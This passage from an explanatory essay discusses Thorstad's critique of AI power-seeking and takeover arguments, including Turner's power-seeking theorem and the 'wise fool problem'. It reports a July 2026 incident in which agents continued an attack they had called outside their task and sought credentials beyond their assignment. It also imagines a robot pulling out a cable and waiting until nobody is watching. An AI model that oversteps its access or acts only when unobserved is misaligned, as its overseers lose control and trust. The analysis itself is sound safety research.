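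Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may be unwilling to sacrifice the rest for one of them.

The robot's extra 20 percentage points are an instance of Goal Realization, and they exist whether or not the robot has any model. Goal Realization might not lead to Goal Pursuit if the robot doesn't know about the benefit or has other objectives. A queryable model removes only the first obstacle. We assumed the second away by giving the robot a single objective.

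Garfinkel had made a similar objection on Open Philanthropy's form. He imagined a planner whose trainers gave it negative feedback for anything close to violence and also for walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building had only one such door, so the system learned to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building it sometimes uses a fire exit, but it still avoids violence. Its objectives are slightly wrong, yet it doesn't seek power. It avoids violence because it rates violent plans very badly, not because it overlooks their benefits, as Carlsmith's grid system would have to overlook the benefits of power.

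Carlsmith largely accepted that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism, but he questioned whether such an aversion would be deep enough to survive as the system became more capable. For example, a system trained not to murder people might freeze them instead. We would also want the system to seek some kinds of power, such as useful information. He also thinks that people readily seek power when it takes little effort. Few would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This is compatible with Thorstad's example, since picking up the cheque needn't harm anyone. The difficult cases are those in which the system can easily gain power in a way that does great harm to everyone else.

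The degree of misalignment also matters. Thorstad points out that a system would be misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, but nobody would expect that to cause a catastrophe. The argument needs systems that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else so much that it outweighs the loss. He doubts that ordinary training errors would produce such severe misalignment, because capable language models understand what people want. When he told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research.

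That answer is weak evidence about behaviour. In the July 2026 incident, most of the agents that had said the attack was outside their task carried on anyway, and many agents wanted credentials or shared infrastructure to complete a narrow assignment. This looks like Goal Pursuit on a small scale, though it is still very far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It makes it harder to argue that current training reliably prevents such behaviour.

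Mathematical results about power-seeking don't close this gap either, even though they assume perfect planning. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the best long-run value an agent could get from $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The theorem is roughly that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent has more power in states that leave it more options. Shutdown leaves only one option. If an agent can choose between being off and three other permanent outcomes, and we assign the four outcomes different rewards at random, being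 off will be best only a quarter of the time.

An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on the ones we might have assigned to it. Thorstad imagines adding a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, counting options implies that most reward functions favour going there, so we could prevent agents from causing harm by giving them sheep to count. If this seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting options is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

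Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), describes a "wise fool problem" in power-seeking arguments. They treat AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity, with flexible representations and strong abilities to reason and plan, but too foolish to represent or respond to the reasons against doing so. The queryable-model reading makes the half of this problem about representing reasons more pressing, because a system that can predict how people would react to a takeover attempt can presumably also predict what they would lose if it succeeded, and that its designers would object.

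Thorstad recognises that whether it responds to those reasons is a separate question. The querying robot could query its model to predict what its designers would think if it pulled out the cable. That prediction gives it a reason to leave the cable alone if it cares about their approval, but a reason to wait until nobody is watching if it cares only about deliveries.
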